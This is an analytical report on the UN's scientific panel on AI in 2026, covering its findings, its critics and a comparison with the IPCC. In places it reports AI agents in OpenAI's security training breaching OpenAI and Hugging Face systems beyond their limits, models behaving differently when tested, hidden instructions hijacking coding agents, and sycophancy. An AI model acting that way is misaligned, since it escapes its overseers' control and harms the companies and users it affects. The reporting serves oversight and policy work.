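On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The preliminary report took the first result from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, and the other two from Epoch AI, a research group.

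News reports gave more attention to the estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal with little supervision. The figure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then finds the length at which an agent succeeds about half the time. A result of "one hour" refers to tasks that take an expert an hour, however long the agent takes.

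The range of four to seven months covers two doubling times, 6.6 months in earlier years and 4.6 months since October 2024. An agent that can handle one-hour tasks today would handle tasks of about three and a half hours after a year at the slower rate, and about six hours at the faster one.

Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reported that "task complexity" was doubling. The Panel's summary refers to length, but a note under its chart says the benchmark measures "complexity", so the confusion started in the report. Length is the better word, since a long task may be tedious rather than complex. The trend also covers mainly software work, and agents may be improving at a different rate in law or nursing.

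The Panel also wrote that "AI developers" were reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code. It cited an April 2026 blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, so the figure covers only Google and was reported by Google itself.

Later events in 2026 overtook several of these figures:

- **Task length.** The Panel expected agents to complete tasks "soon" that take programmers days or weeks, if the trend continued. By December the best models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.
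- **Mathematics.** In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, according to Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* That is well beyond the test problems the Panel cited.
- **Revenue.** The Panel put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $25 billion. It was about $50 billion by the end of November, according to Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*
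- **Code.** Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* This weakens any inference from the 75% figure that AI already develops itself.

### Findings in the other six domains

**Science, health, education and agriculture.** The Panel found that AI built for a specific task brings measurable benefits when people and institutions are ready to use it. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. The preliminary report attributes part of this success to an existing care network that could treat the patients.

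The clearest example is an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye. In mathematics practice, students using an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students using a tutoring version that gave hints did 127% better. But in a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The tutoring version reduced this harm. The experiment supports the Panel's view that access to AI is not enough, though it covers only one subject in one country.

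Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ widely. Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while others expect national output to be 5% to 7% higher. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. Evidence on jobs is mixed. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, but Danish data show almost no effect.

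The Panel reported one of these forecasts carelessly. In the main text, it says economists, AI researchers and other forecasters expect AI to contribute about 1.2% a year to American productivity by 2030. In a footnote, it gives 1.2% as total productivity growth from all causes. If the footnote is right, AI's contribution would be much smaller.

**Security and the environment.** On a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce known software flaws, the best systems succeeded in 83.1% of tasks in 2026, up from 22.6% a year earlier. The same skill helps defenders find flaws and attackers exploit them. Agents can also be attacked themselves. In one study, hidden instructions tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts. The Panel reports much less about the environment, listing rising use of energy, water and minerals without giving totals for any of them.

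**Human rights, information and democracy.** In experiments, the way developers trained AI models made them up to 51% more persuasive, and the instructions developers gave them increased persuasiveness by up to another 27%. Raters judged 15% to 40% of the most persuasive models' claims to be probable misinformation, yet these claims persuaded people as well as true ones did. A study of 37 countries found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably, perhaps because state media shape the text the models are trained on.

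**Culture, personal wellbeing and children.** People speak more than 7,000 languages, but most AI models work well in only a few. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Panel also cites an estimate that people have used AI to make sexualised images of 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries. At least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, before there is good evidence on whether this is safe.

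**Governance.** The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to companies' voluntary commitments, and found that these instruments rarely include a way to measure their effect. The finding is useful to both sides of the February vote, since it gives the United States a reason to doubt that more rules will help and supporters of regulation a reason to want better ones.

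### Evidence that may come too late

The Panel calls its central problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they regulate, but by the time they have it, the harm may be under way or hard to reverse. The idea appears in the International AI Safety Report, which the Panel cites and which Bengio also chairs.

The preliminary report gives several reasons for the delay. Developers know the most about their models and largely design the safety tests themselves. A model can score well because its training data contained the answers. Many tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave well in a test but not in ordinary use.

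Waiting for more evidence carries different risks in different areas. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model and keep a copy, so a government that waits for proof of misuse cannot recall the model. Early evidence about the economy can mislead, because firms may need years to reorganise around a new technology before their output rises, as they did with electricity. Small effects today therefore do not rule out large ones later.

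A government that knows about the dilemma must still decide which mistake is worse. It may burden companies to prevent a harm that never arrives, or wait and fail to prevent one that it cannot undo. When Guterres told governments "do not wait", he made a judgement about those risks that cannot rest on the evidence alone.

The Panel describes remedies that would shorten the delay, including tests in realistic settings, monitoring of AI systems after release, and shared incident records like those in other high-risk industries. A government sceptical of regulation could support them too, since better evidence might show that a feared harm is rare.

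### A definition without developers

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, made the first detailed criticism of the report's language. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to the report's definition of AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act".

Salvaggio compared the Panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and said that they "are designed to operate" with varying autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, though the EU restored the reference to design in its AI Act a year later. The Panel's version mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio fears that governments without their own experts will adopt this framing and blame "AI" for harms that companies could have prevented.

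He is right about the definition and about some of the prose. The Panel wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or excessive flattery, to prolong conversations. In fact, companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The Panel mentioned that preference but not that companies train chatbots on the ratings.

But Salvaggio overstates his case when he calls the people responsible for such harms "effectively absent" from the report. The preliminary report states that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It also calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio quotes a passage attributing harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, but treats it as an exception.

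Bengio had made Salvaggio's main point two weeks earlier, at the launch. According to the United Nations transcript, he told reporters that technology "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives" and that people can change those rules. The Panel could fix the definition in 2027 by adding a few words about who sets a system's goals.

### Disagreement, evidence and emphasis

Tucker and colleagues made a broader complaint on 8 July. They accused the Panel of presenting "a smoothed broad consensus" when its mandate, as they read it, was to document disagreements too.

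The charge is partly fair. The Panel notes where studies conflict, as in the findings on jobs and growth, and lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. But it does not say where its members disagree or how sure they are of each finding, and it has no standard confidence terms like the IPCC's.

One passage directly supports the critics' case by presenting a contested claim as settled. In discussing false information, it refers to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes". Fifteen pages later, a box on elections explains that some experts link recent cases to AI interference and others dispute the link.

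Their complaint about evidence from developers applies to only some of the figures. The 75% figure for code is a company's assessment of itself, but the figure for task length comes from METR and Epoch AI, which do not build the models they measure. The box on cyberattacks also relies heavily on Anthropic's posts about its own Mythos model, along with one by Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

A health figure has the same weakness. The Panel reports that an AI assistant in "a national digital health application" reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. It cites a trade-magazine article about a tool from the health arm of Sber, the Russian bank where Panel member Andrei Neznamov works, but doesn't name the tool or its maker in its text.

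The space given to each subject gives little support to Tucker and colleagues' complaint about the emphasis on catastrophic risk. Six of the eight sections in the chapter on the overall evidence deal mainly with subjects such as concentrated power, unequal access, false information and human rights. Only the sections on measuring AI and on agents focus on the most advanced systems.

The complaint applies more strongly to how the Panel presented the report. On its web page, the Panel says the "central warning" is that safeguards are failing to keep pace with capabilities. Bengio warned of "catastrophic harm" in the press release, and Ressa said there that the risks were "too high", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Reuters put catastrophic risk in its headline. Many officials will have seen that message without reading the report's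 pages on Tigrinya.

Tucker and colleagues also argued that the Panel neglected laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. They wrote that the Panel risked pushing states towards arbitrary action by calling existing governance inadequate. Their example was the American order of June 2026 that made Anthropic withdraw two models for 18 days, but that order came before the report and so cannot have been an effect of it. The Panel also wrote that "most instruments needed already exist", though it said little about how particular laws have worked, which a government drafting its own would want to know.

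### The Global AI Fund

Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, argued in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026) that the Panel contradicts itself in its treatment of poorer countries. In McNeil's view, the Panel criticises the power of a few companies while promoting a spread of AI that depends on them.

McNeil's main example is a Global AI Fund, which would help countries pay for computing power, data and skills. He wrote that the fund could deepen the dependence it was meant to reduce if it relied on money, models or computing time from large technology companies. A country might build its own data centre but still fill it with Nvidia's chips and run OpenAI's models on them.

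McNeil inaccurately calls the fund "the Panel's proposed response". The preliminary report attributes the proposal to Guterres and says only that financing of this kind "may help". The UN's advisory body had suggested a global fund for AI in 2024.

His economic argument is still sound, and the Panel partly shares it. The Panel warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while "losing practical control". It did not compare ways of paying for the fund or examine whether company donations would add to that loss of control. Governments would need that analysis before deciding whether to contribute.

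McNeil also faults the Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over AI. This criticism applies to the mandate, because states barred the Panel from recommending any reforms.

### The September brief

The Panel's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concerns an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests acted outside their limits and compromised parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the brief, no person directed the individual steps. The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research.

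In July the Panel had relied mainly on laboratory studies for its warnings about control. The new case involved damage to real systems at two companies. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel's press release for the brief, Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together that summer: "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". A goal is misaligned when it conflicts with what people intended.

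The Panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Panel's main conclusion was that stopping this incident does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents. Greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide what it does.

The Panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but it also refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety. Both decisions fit the evidence, because one incident shows that such a failure is possible but not how often failures occur or how bad the next one would be.

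The press release was less careful. It said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a sweeping claim to base largely on one case. It also acknowledged that the more ordinary "immediate lesson" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity.

### Misalignment or corporate misconduct

Three of the July critics returned to that ordinary explanation two weeks later. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the Panel had presented a company's failure of security and oversight as a mystery about machines.

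They first asked, reasonably, why the Panel had chosen this case. In July the Panel had listed possible subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control. Ressa told reporters that members had discussed a brief on children. The Panel had reserved the right to respond to pressing issues as they arose, and a breach involving two well-known companies qualifies. But the choice also matched Bengio's long-standing concerns, and it would have helped to explain how the members made it.

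The critics' second objection was that the Panel wrote of agents taking a risk "willingly", as if they had human motives. The brief includes a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are "shorthand for observable, goal-directed behavior" and do not imply humanlike minds. The note adds that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. This is the closest the Panel's publications come to answering Salvaggio, although the word "willingly" is hard to reconcile with it.

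The critics' main argument was that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". In their view, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal without legitimate ways to reach it, so a harmful shortcut was the logical result. Yet this is close to what researchers mean by misalignment, which is when a system pursues its goal in a way its makers did not want. The two sides largely agree about what happened, but the Panel focused on whether the same thing could happen with more capable agents, while the critics focused on who should be liable.

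Governments need answers to both questions. A court could make OpenAI compensate Hugging Face for the breach without anyone learning how to prevent another. The prospect of paying damages might also persuade companies to invest in safeguards, a link the Panel made.

The Panel called civil liability "one established way" to place costs on those responsible, but added that causation and reasonable care are hard to establish for advanced AI, and that some losses may be too large for one company to cover. Tucker and colleagues wanted the Panel to give liability more weight. Their criticism of the balance is reasonable, since by their account the brief deals mainly with alignment and technical controls.

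The critics were less fair about the Panel's treatment of catastrophic risk. The Panel reported that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. In October the critics objected that the Panel had used this neutral wording to justify concern, even though in July they had asked it to make disagreement visible.

Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI safety in Australia, had defended the brief's approach in the press release. She said that aviation and medicine already use incident reports and independent scrutiny, but that those practices may not be enough for more capable agents. She wanted safeguards to cover "both the AI itself and the system around it", which would include the company's own security.

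### Whether the texts stayed non-prescriptive

At the July launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Ressa admitted that the answer "may sound like a cop-out". She said the Panel leaves policy to governments, which is why its report is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila", according to the United Nations transcript. Bengio repeated his argument from June that recommendations would politicise the work.

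The preliminary report is less restrained than its Co-Chairs. The Panel wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. It said the "most urgent governance shift required" is from policing content to regulating the systems that spread it. It also said agentic AI "demands action" and described a UN-based platform for talks between governments, companies and scientists as "one promising option".

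These sentences are recommendations to governments, even if they leave out the details. The suggestion of a UN platform is especially awkward because the United States had objected to the UN's role in AI, and a UN body was now proposing to expand it. Deadline pressure may explain some of the wording, since seven groups drafted quickly and a phrase such as "is needed" is easy to include by accident in a summary of research.

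Other passages show how the Panel could have kept to the rule. It wrote that banning all use of generative AI by children would conflict with beneficial uses in education and healthcare, and would not protect adults. Here the Panel described the consequences of a ban and left the decision to governments, which can accept that description and still choose a ban.

The September brief follows this approach more closely. According to the Panel's page on the brief, it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any. The selection can still steer readers, as the dispute over liability shows. A government that finds several pages on technical controls and much less on lawsuits may conclude that the Panel prefers technical controls.

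## How much control governments should have: the comparison with the IPCC

Three weeks after the General Assembly created the Panel, Chatham House noted that supporters and critics had been quick to call it an "IPCC for AI". The label fits the Panel's purpose, since both bodies summarise existing research for governments. The IPCC describes its assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and states chose almost the same wording for the Panel.

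Governments have more control over the IPCC than over the Panel, so likening the two is misleading on this point. The IPCC belongs to its member governments, which decide what its reports will cover and approve the summaries sentence by sentence. No government can change what the Panel writes. A government that distrusts a scientific assessment might trust it more if its own diplomats had a say in the text, though giving a rival's diplomats a say too might reduce that trust.

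### How an IPCC report is made

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It had 195 member governments, according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Environment and Water's *About IPCC*, before the United States announced its withdrawal in January 2026. The IPCC's *Principles and Procedures* explains that the members make all major decisions at plenary sessions.

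The IPCC works in cycles. In each cycle, three working groups each write a long report, one on the physical science of climate change, one on its impacts and one on ways to limit it. A shorter synthesis report then combines the three. The sixth cycle ran from October 2015 to July 2023 and produced seven reports, including some on special topics, according to the *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey*.

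The IPCC (2013) sets out the steps for producing a report in its *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication of IPCC Reports*. The process begins with a scoping meeting, where experts nominated by governments, observer organisations and members of the Bureau (the IPCC's elected leadership) draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

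Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. Each working group's Bureau selects the authors and may add experts it knows from their publications. Each team should normally include at least two authors from developing countries. For the sixth assessment, the Bureaus selected 743 authors and review editors from about 2,827 nominations, according to *How does the IPCC select its authors?* (IPCC, 2024). They are volunteers, like the Panel's members.

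The IPCC can take years to produce a report. For its working group on physical science, it asked for nominations on 15 September 2017 and chose 234 experts from 64 countries at the end of January 2018. Governments approved the group's report in August 2021, three and a half years after the experts were chosen.

Drafting and review take up most of that time. Experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and any interested expert can register to do so. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on a second draft, which comes with a first version of the summary for policymakers. Governments also send written comments on the final draft of the summary. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have taken the comments seriously.

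Reviewers sent 206,478 comments on the IPCC's sixth assessment, according to *How does the IPCC review process work?* (IPCC, 2024). That is about 278 for each of the 743 experts. Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies once the report is finished.

Finally, government delegates meet the authors to approve the summary line by line. The delegates must agree on every sentence, but the authors decide whether a proposed change is scientifically correct, according to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*. The delegates then "accept" the full report without reviewing its text, and its cover must carry a notice that they have not approved it in detail. For the synthesis report, they approve the summary line by line and "adopt" the longer text section by section, a page or less at a time.

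The authors must also use what the IPCC calls "calibrated uncertainty language", which is a set of standard terms for how confident they are in a finding, based mainly on the strength of the evidence and how far the research agrees. Where a competing view has significant scientific support, they should describe it and the arguments for it.

### The dispute over the next climate reports

Governments also set the IPCC's schedule, so they can delay a report before anyone has read it. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and six months later governments agreed to publish its synthesis report in 2029, according to *Q&A* (Keating, 2026). They have since failed at six sessions in a row to set dates for the three working-group reports that come before it, although authors are already drafting them.

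The disagreement is about the "global stocktake", a formal review of the world's progress under the Paris Agreement. The next one is due to conclude at a UN summit in late 2028, and many governments want all three reports by then. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in calling for the reports on impacts and on limiting climate change to come out afterwards.

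India, Saudi Arabia and China argued for publishing in 2029, saying the extra time would let authors include more research by scholars in developing countries, according to The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026). Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, adds that the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedule leaves them less than three years. She describes the slower schedule as a reasonable pace that avoids "politicising" climate science.

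Other developing countries want the reports sooner. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief it was a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying science that could save lives. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that both camps say they want to include developing countries.

In October 2026, delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four schedules for the IPCC's reports. Bomzan reports that all four put the physical science report in April or May 2028. Two would deliver the other two reports by October 2028, a third would delay the one on limiting climate change until February 2029, and the fourth would delay both until the spring and summer of 2029. The delegates could not choose a schedule, and the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session.

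Governments resumed it online in December. Early on 4 December they agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the schedule until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had said in April that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted a slower schedule have got one, even though governments as a whole never agreed to it.

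Governments also have influence over the IPCC through its funding. Its budget came under heavy pressure after the United States withdrew, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026), and without the December deal it would have had no budget for 2027. The deal encouraged Skea, but Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, said the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions".

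### The two bodies side by side

| | IPCC | AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Its member governments | The General Assembly created it; members serve in a personal capacity |
| Who picks the experts | Governments and observer organisations nominate; the Bureau selects | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call; the Assembly appoints them |
| Who sets the questions | Governments agree on each report's outline | The Assembly set the broad subject; members choose the topics |
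| Review | Two rounds with outside experts, the second also with governments; a further government round on the summary | Members review each other's drafts; no outside peer review mentioned in the first report |
| Approval | Governments approve the summary line by line | Members agree among themselves; governments have no say over the text |
| Frequency | Several reports in a cycle of almost eight years (the sixth) | One report a year, plus thematic briefs |
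| Size | 743 authors and review editors (sixth assessment) | 40 members |
| Rules of procedure | Governments adopt and publish them | Members devise their own |
| Confidence terms | Required | No standard terms in the first report |

The biodiversity panel IPBES (Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services) works faster than the IPCC but more slowly than the AI panel. Oweke puts its assessment cycle at three years, against six or seven for the IPCC. According to him, its member governments help define the questions, review drafts, approve the summaries and set the rules, much as they do at the IPCC.

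The gap is smaller than those figures suggest, because an IPCC cycle includes several reports. The physical science report took three and a half years from the selection of its authors. IPBES can produce a government-approved assessment in about three years. Both are still much slower than the Panel's yearly schedule.

### The case for government approval

*How does the IPCC approve reports?* (IPCC, 2024) argues that government endorsement supports a report's authority. The people who will use the report have questioned the people who wrote it and accepted the answers. A minister who later dismisses a finding has to explain why the country's own diplomats agreed to it.

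This matters most for the summary, which far more people read than the full report. *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on the IPCC, describes how sentences from the summary end up in ministers' speeches, news coverage and international negotiations. Line-by-line discussion can also improve the writing, since a delegate who doesn't understand a sentence can ask the authors to clarify it.

Recent American policy suggests that approval does not bind governments for long, especially after an election. The United States took part in approving the last summary of the IPCC's sixth assessment, then announced that it was leaving the IPCC. It turned against the AI Panel in less than six months.

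Approval may still help inside countries, where officials, opposition parties and campaigners can quote an approved finding to a government that would rather ignore it. The AI Panel's findings don't have that advantage, so their influence depends on the quality of the evidence and the authors' reputation.

### The case against it

Governments can use approval to weaken a text. During talks on the latest synthesis report, Finland tried to include a statement that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the statement did not appear in the summary, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

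The authors' right to reject incorrect changes does little to prevent omissions, because a summary can omit an important fact and still contain no false sentences. The fact may appear in the full report, but few politicians will see it there.

The struggle can start before the authors have written anything. *Governmental Approval*, another chapter on the IPCC, reports that some governments have opposed references to "fossil fuel" or national climate pledges. Oil-producing states wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change, and some disputes carried over from the UN climate negotiations.

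The same thing could have happened to the AI Panel's July report if it had needed every government's agreement. China or Russia might have wanted to remove the finding on language models and media control, and the United States might have objected to the passages on the power of a few private companies. A single delegation could have blocked either point.

In *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*, a submission from an American taxpayers' foundation, Nabil (2025) warned that government control of nominations could favour scientists with close government ties over the leading experts in a field. He wanted nominations open to everyone, including people who put themselves forward. The UN's open call largely followed that approach.

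### The split of 2025

Oweke describes the problem as balancing political legitimacy with scientific credibility. Governments see a body as legitimate when it responds to their priorities and represents different national circumstances. Its findings are credible when the scientists use rigorous methods and are free to report evidence governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages credibility, but a panel completely cut off from governments may produce work they find irrelevant.

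In the 2025 negotiations, developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and what Oweke calls a "tenuous link", through which governments would give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. Northern states opposed both. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so "tenuous" is one side's description. The May draft, which included a plenary and an appointment committee, came closest to the developing countries' position.

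Northern states won most of this argument, since the only remaining regular link is the Co-Chairs' dialogue with the Assembly. Developing countries made a small gain on nominations. The June drafts of the UN General Assembly resolution would have had the Secretary-General consider nominations from states "and other nominations", but the final text mentions only those from states.

The Northern position also addressed one of Washington's later objections, because a formal link would have given authoritarian governments a way to influence the Panel. But without that link, American diplomats cannot amend a finding they think is wrong, which they could do at the IPCC.

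Approval by consensus gives power to any state willing to refuse to agree. India and Saudi Arabia have used that power at the IPCC, while the Pacific islands, which want the science quickly, have had to wait. The climate dispute therefore suggests that consensus approval would not have given developing countries as a group more influence over the AI panel.

The Panel gained some of its independence because the states negotiating over AI could not agree on detailed principles. They adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency", as Oweke puts it, and left the 40 members to write their own rules. At the IPCC and IPBES, by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides on conflicts of interest, drafting, approval and the role of experts.

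Oweke thinks the Panel can still earn legitimacy if it is open about its procedures, shows that it makes decisions independently and reflects a range of perspectives in its reports. It also needs rigorous ways to select evidence and review drafts to be credible. None of this requires government approval. He thinks the decisions members make before the first full report in 2027 will determine whether governments treat the Panel as an authority.

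### The Oxford proposal

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to give governments a formal role without letting any one of them block a report. Their design, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has three levels:

- **An advisory council of 40 states.** The General Assembly would elect the states for three years. They would approve the experts, the budget and the final report.
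- **A committee of 15 to 20 experts.** These would have no direct ties to industry or government. They would write the annual report and agree on it by consensus.
- **Four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists each.** They would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its use for the UN's development goals. Each would publish a report and a six-month update every year.

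That makes 75 to 100 experts in all, roughly twice the actual Panel's 40 members. The division of labour would have suited the workload, since the Panel's members must cover every subject themselves and also write the overall report.

The council would aim for consensus on the annual report but could approve it by a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A state that disagreed with a passage could add a footnote saying so. If the climate summary had followed these rules, Saudi Arabia would have needed 26 allies to remove a sentence about fossil fuels, and without them it could only have objected in a footnote.

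Morse and colleagues took the idea of a smaller council from two UN-linked technical agencies. The International Civil Aviation Organization has a council of 36 states, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a board of 35. They argued that states' support would give the reports more publicity and more influence on policy, and that a yearly deadline left no time to seek consensus as the IPCC does.

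The Oxford rules' solution to blocking creates the danger that a two-thirds majority of the council could overrule the experts. At the IPCC, by contrast, the authors can reject a change that is scientifically wrong. If the council had the same make-up as the Assembly, the Group of 77 and China would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, enough to rewrite a passage without any other state's support.

The bloc rarely votes together on every detail, and the proposal would reserve some seats for each region and encourage the election of leading AI countries. But even the possibility of a bloc vote would strengthen the United States' complaint about political control. The risk would be lower if the experts had the right to refuse changes that contradict the evidence and the council published the experts' original wording next to any amendment.

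The proposal also leaves open what happens if 14 states refuse to approve a report. The experts might publish it anyway, which would make approval largely symbolic, or hold it back, which would let a minority of the council block it.

States gave the 40 seats to individual experts instead, which protected the Panel from government control but left it without the formal backing that Morse and colleagues wanted.

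### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

AI changes much faster than the climate or climate research. The IPCC's physical science report took three and a half years from the selection of its authors. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every seven months, the slower end of the range in the Panel's July report, it would grow 64-fold in that time.

IPCC authors may cite research accepted for publication until a few months before the final draft, so they can partly keep up with new studies. The outlines of IPCC reports are harder to adapt, because governments agree on them before the authors start. An outline for an AI report agreed in the summer of 2022 would have predated ChatGPT. The Panel's members can take up a new topic at short notice, as they did for the September brief.

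The two fields also differ in access to evidence. Climate scientists work largely from published studies, and the IPCC asks its authors to rely on peer-reviewed work as far as possible. But in AI, Morse and colleagues wrote, people in industry have "unparalleled information" about what systems can do. Government approval would not make that information public, but individual governments could require companies to disclose it.

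Climate change also has a central measure, the average temperature of the Earth's surface, which scientists can track over more than a century and compare with their models' predictions. AI has no equivalent. An AI model's score in mathematics is a poor guide to whether it will improve a school or put translators out of work, so the Panel needs to judge confidence separately for each kind of claim.

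The contrast is only partial, because much of the IPCC's work is about people rather than temperature. Two of its three working groups study how climate change affects societies and what societies can do about it. Their subjects are closer to most of the Panel's, and their reports are the ones whose dates governments are now disputing. This suggests that line-by-line approval would be even harder for AI than it is for climate science as a whole.

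But the IPCC reports also feed into a treaty process with national targets and disputes over money, which gives governments a strong reason to contest the wording. There is no comparable AI treaty. If the consultations on common understandings in 2027 led to firmer commitments, governments would care more about the Panel's wording and might ask for more control over it.

### What the Panel could borrow from the IPCC

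Open review is the most useful IPCC practice to copy, and it doesn't require government approval. The Panel could publish a draft, invite comments from any qualified expert and later release the comments with its replies. Readers could then see which findings experts disputed, and the Panel could answer the complaint that its July report played down disagreement.

The Panel would have to do this on a much smaller scale than the IPCC, whose authors already struggle. Between the fourth and sixth assessments, review comments rose by more than 260% and the number of climate publications by more than 500%, according to the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023). Even if the Panel received only a hundredth as many comments as the sixth assessment did, each member would have about 50 to answer. The IPCC normally gives experts at least six weeks to review a draft. To allow the same time before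 its next report, due in May 2027, the Panel would need to circulate a draft by about the beginning of March.

Governments could take part in the same review. At the IPCC, each government sends a single set of written comments on the second draft, which the authors must answer but need not accept. If the Panel did the same, developing countries would get some of the influence they wanted in 2025 and no state would get a veto. Publishing every comment would also discourage governments from applying pressure in private.

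The IPCC's "technical papers" offer a faster model for the Panel's thematic briefs. They reuse material from finished reports. Experts and governments get at least four weeks to comment, but governments do not approve the text, and a footnote can record differing views that the paper does not otherwise reflect. The Panel could use a similar review for most of its briefs and skip it in an emergency, as long as it told readers that the brief had not been reviewed.

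Standard confidence terms would help too. The IPCC assesses the strength of the evidence separately from the level of agreement among researchers. This distinction suits AI well, because the evidence that models score higher on tests is strong, but researchers disagree about what the scores mean for ordinary work. Readers of the July report have to judge from the text how strong the evidence is and how far researchers agree.

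The IPCC also has a published procedure for investigating and correcting possible errors. The Panel needs one too, given the small errors in its first report.

Copying these practices would not require perfect rules from the start. Governments have amended the IPCC's procedures at seven sessions since 1999. Some changes followed an outside review by the InterAcademy Council, a network of national science academies. The IPCC adopted the review's main recommendations in October 2010, 22 years after it was founded. These changes strengthened its review of drafts and its rules on sources that had not been peer-reviewed. The AI Panel could ask for a similar review after its first full report, before the Assembly considers whether to continue its mandate.

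## Whether the Panel is independent of companies, donors and the UN

Governments cannot edit the Panel's findings, but other parties also have an interest in them. Some members work for companies whose products the Panel assesses, four donors pay part of its costs, and a UN office with its own policy aims coordinates its secretariat. In 2025 states argued at length about how much influence governments should have, but Oweke recalls that the need to protect the Panel from large technology firms "garnered widespread agreement".

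In June 2026, France said it wanted the Panel free of "considerations of power and money", according to the United Nations transcript. Pakistan asked for safeguards because large companies play such a big part in AI research. Uganda said the Panel must not bend to "competing national or commercial monopolies". Ressa said that the pull of governments and of a "heavily industry-funded field" was real and that the Panel's members had felt it.

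### Members who work for companies

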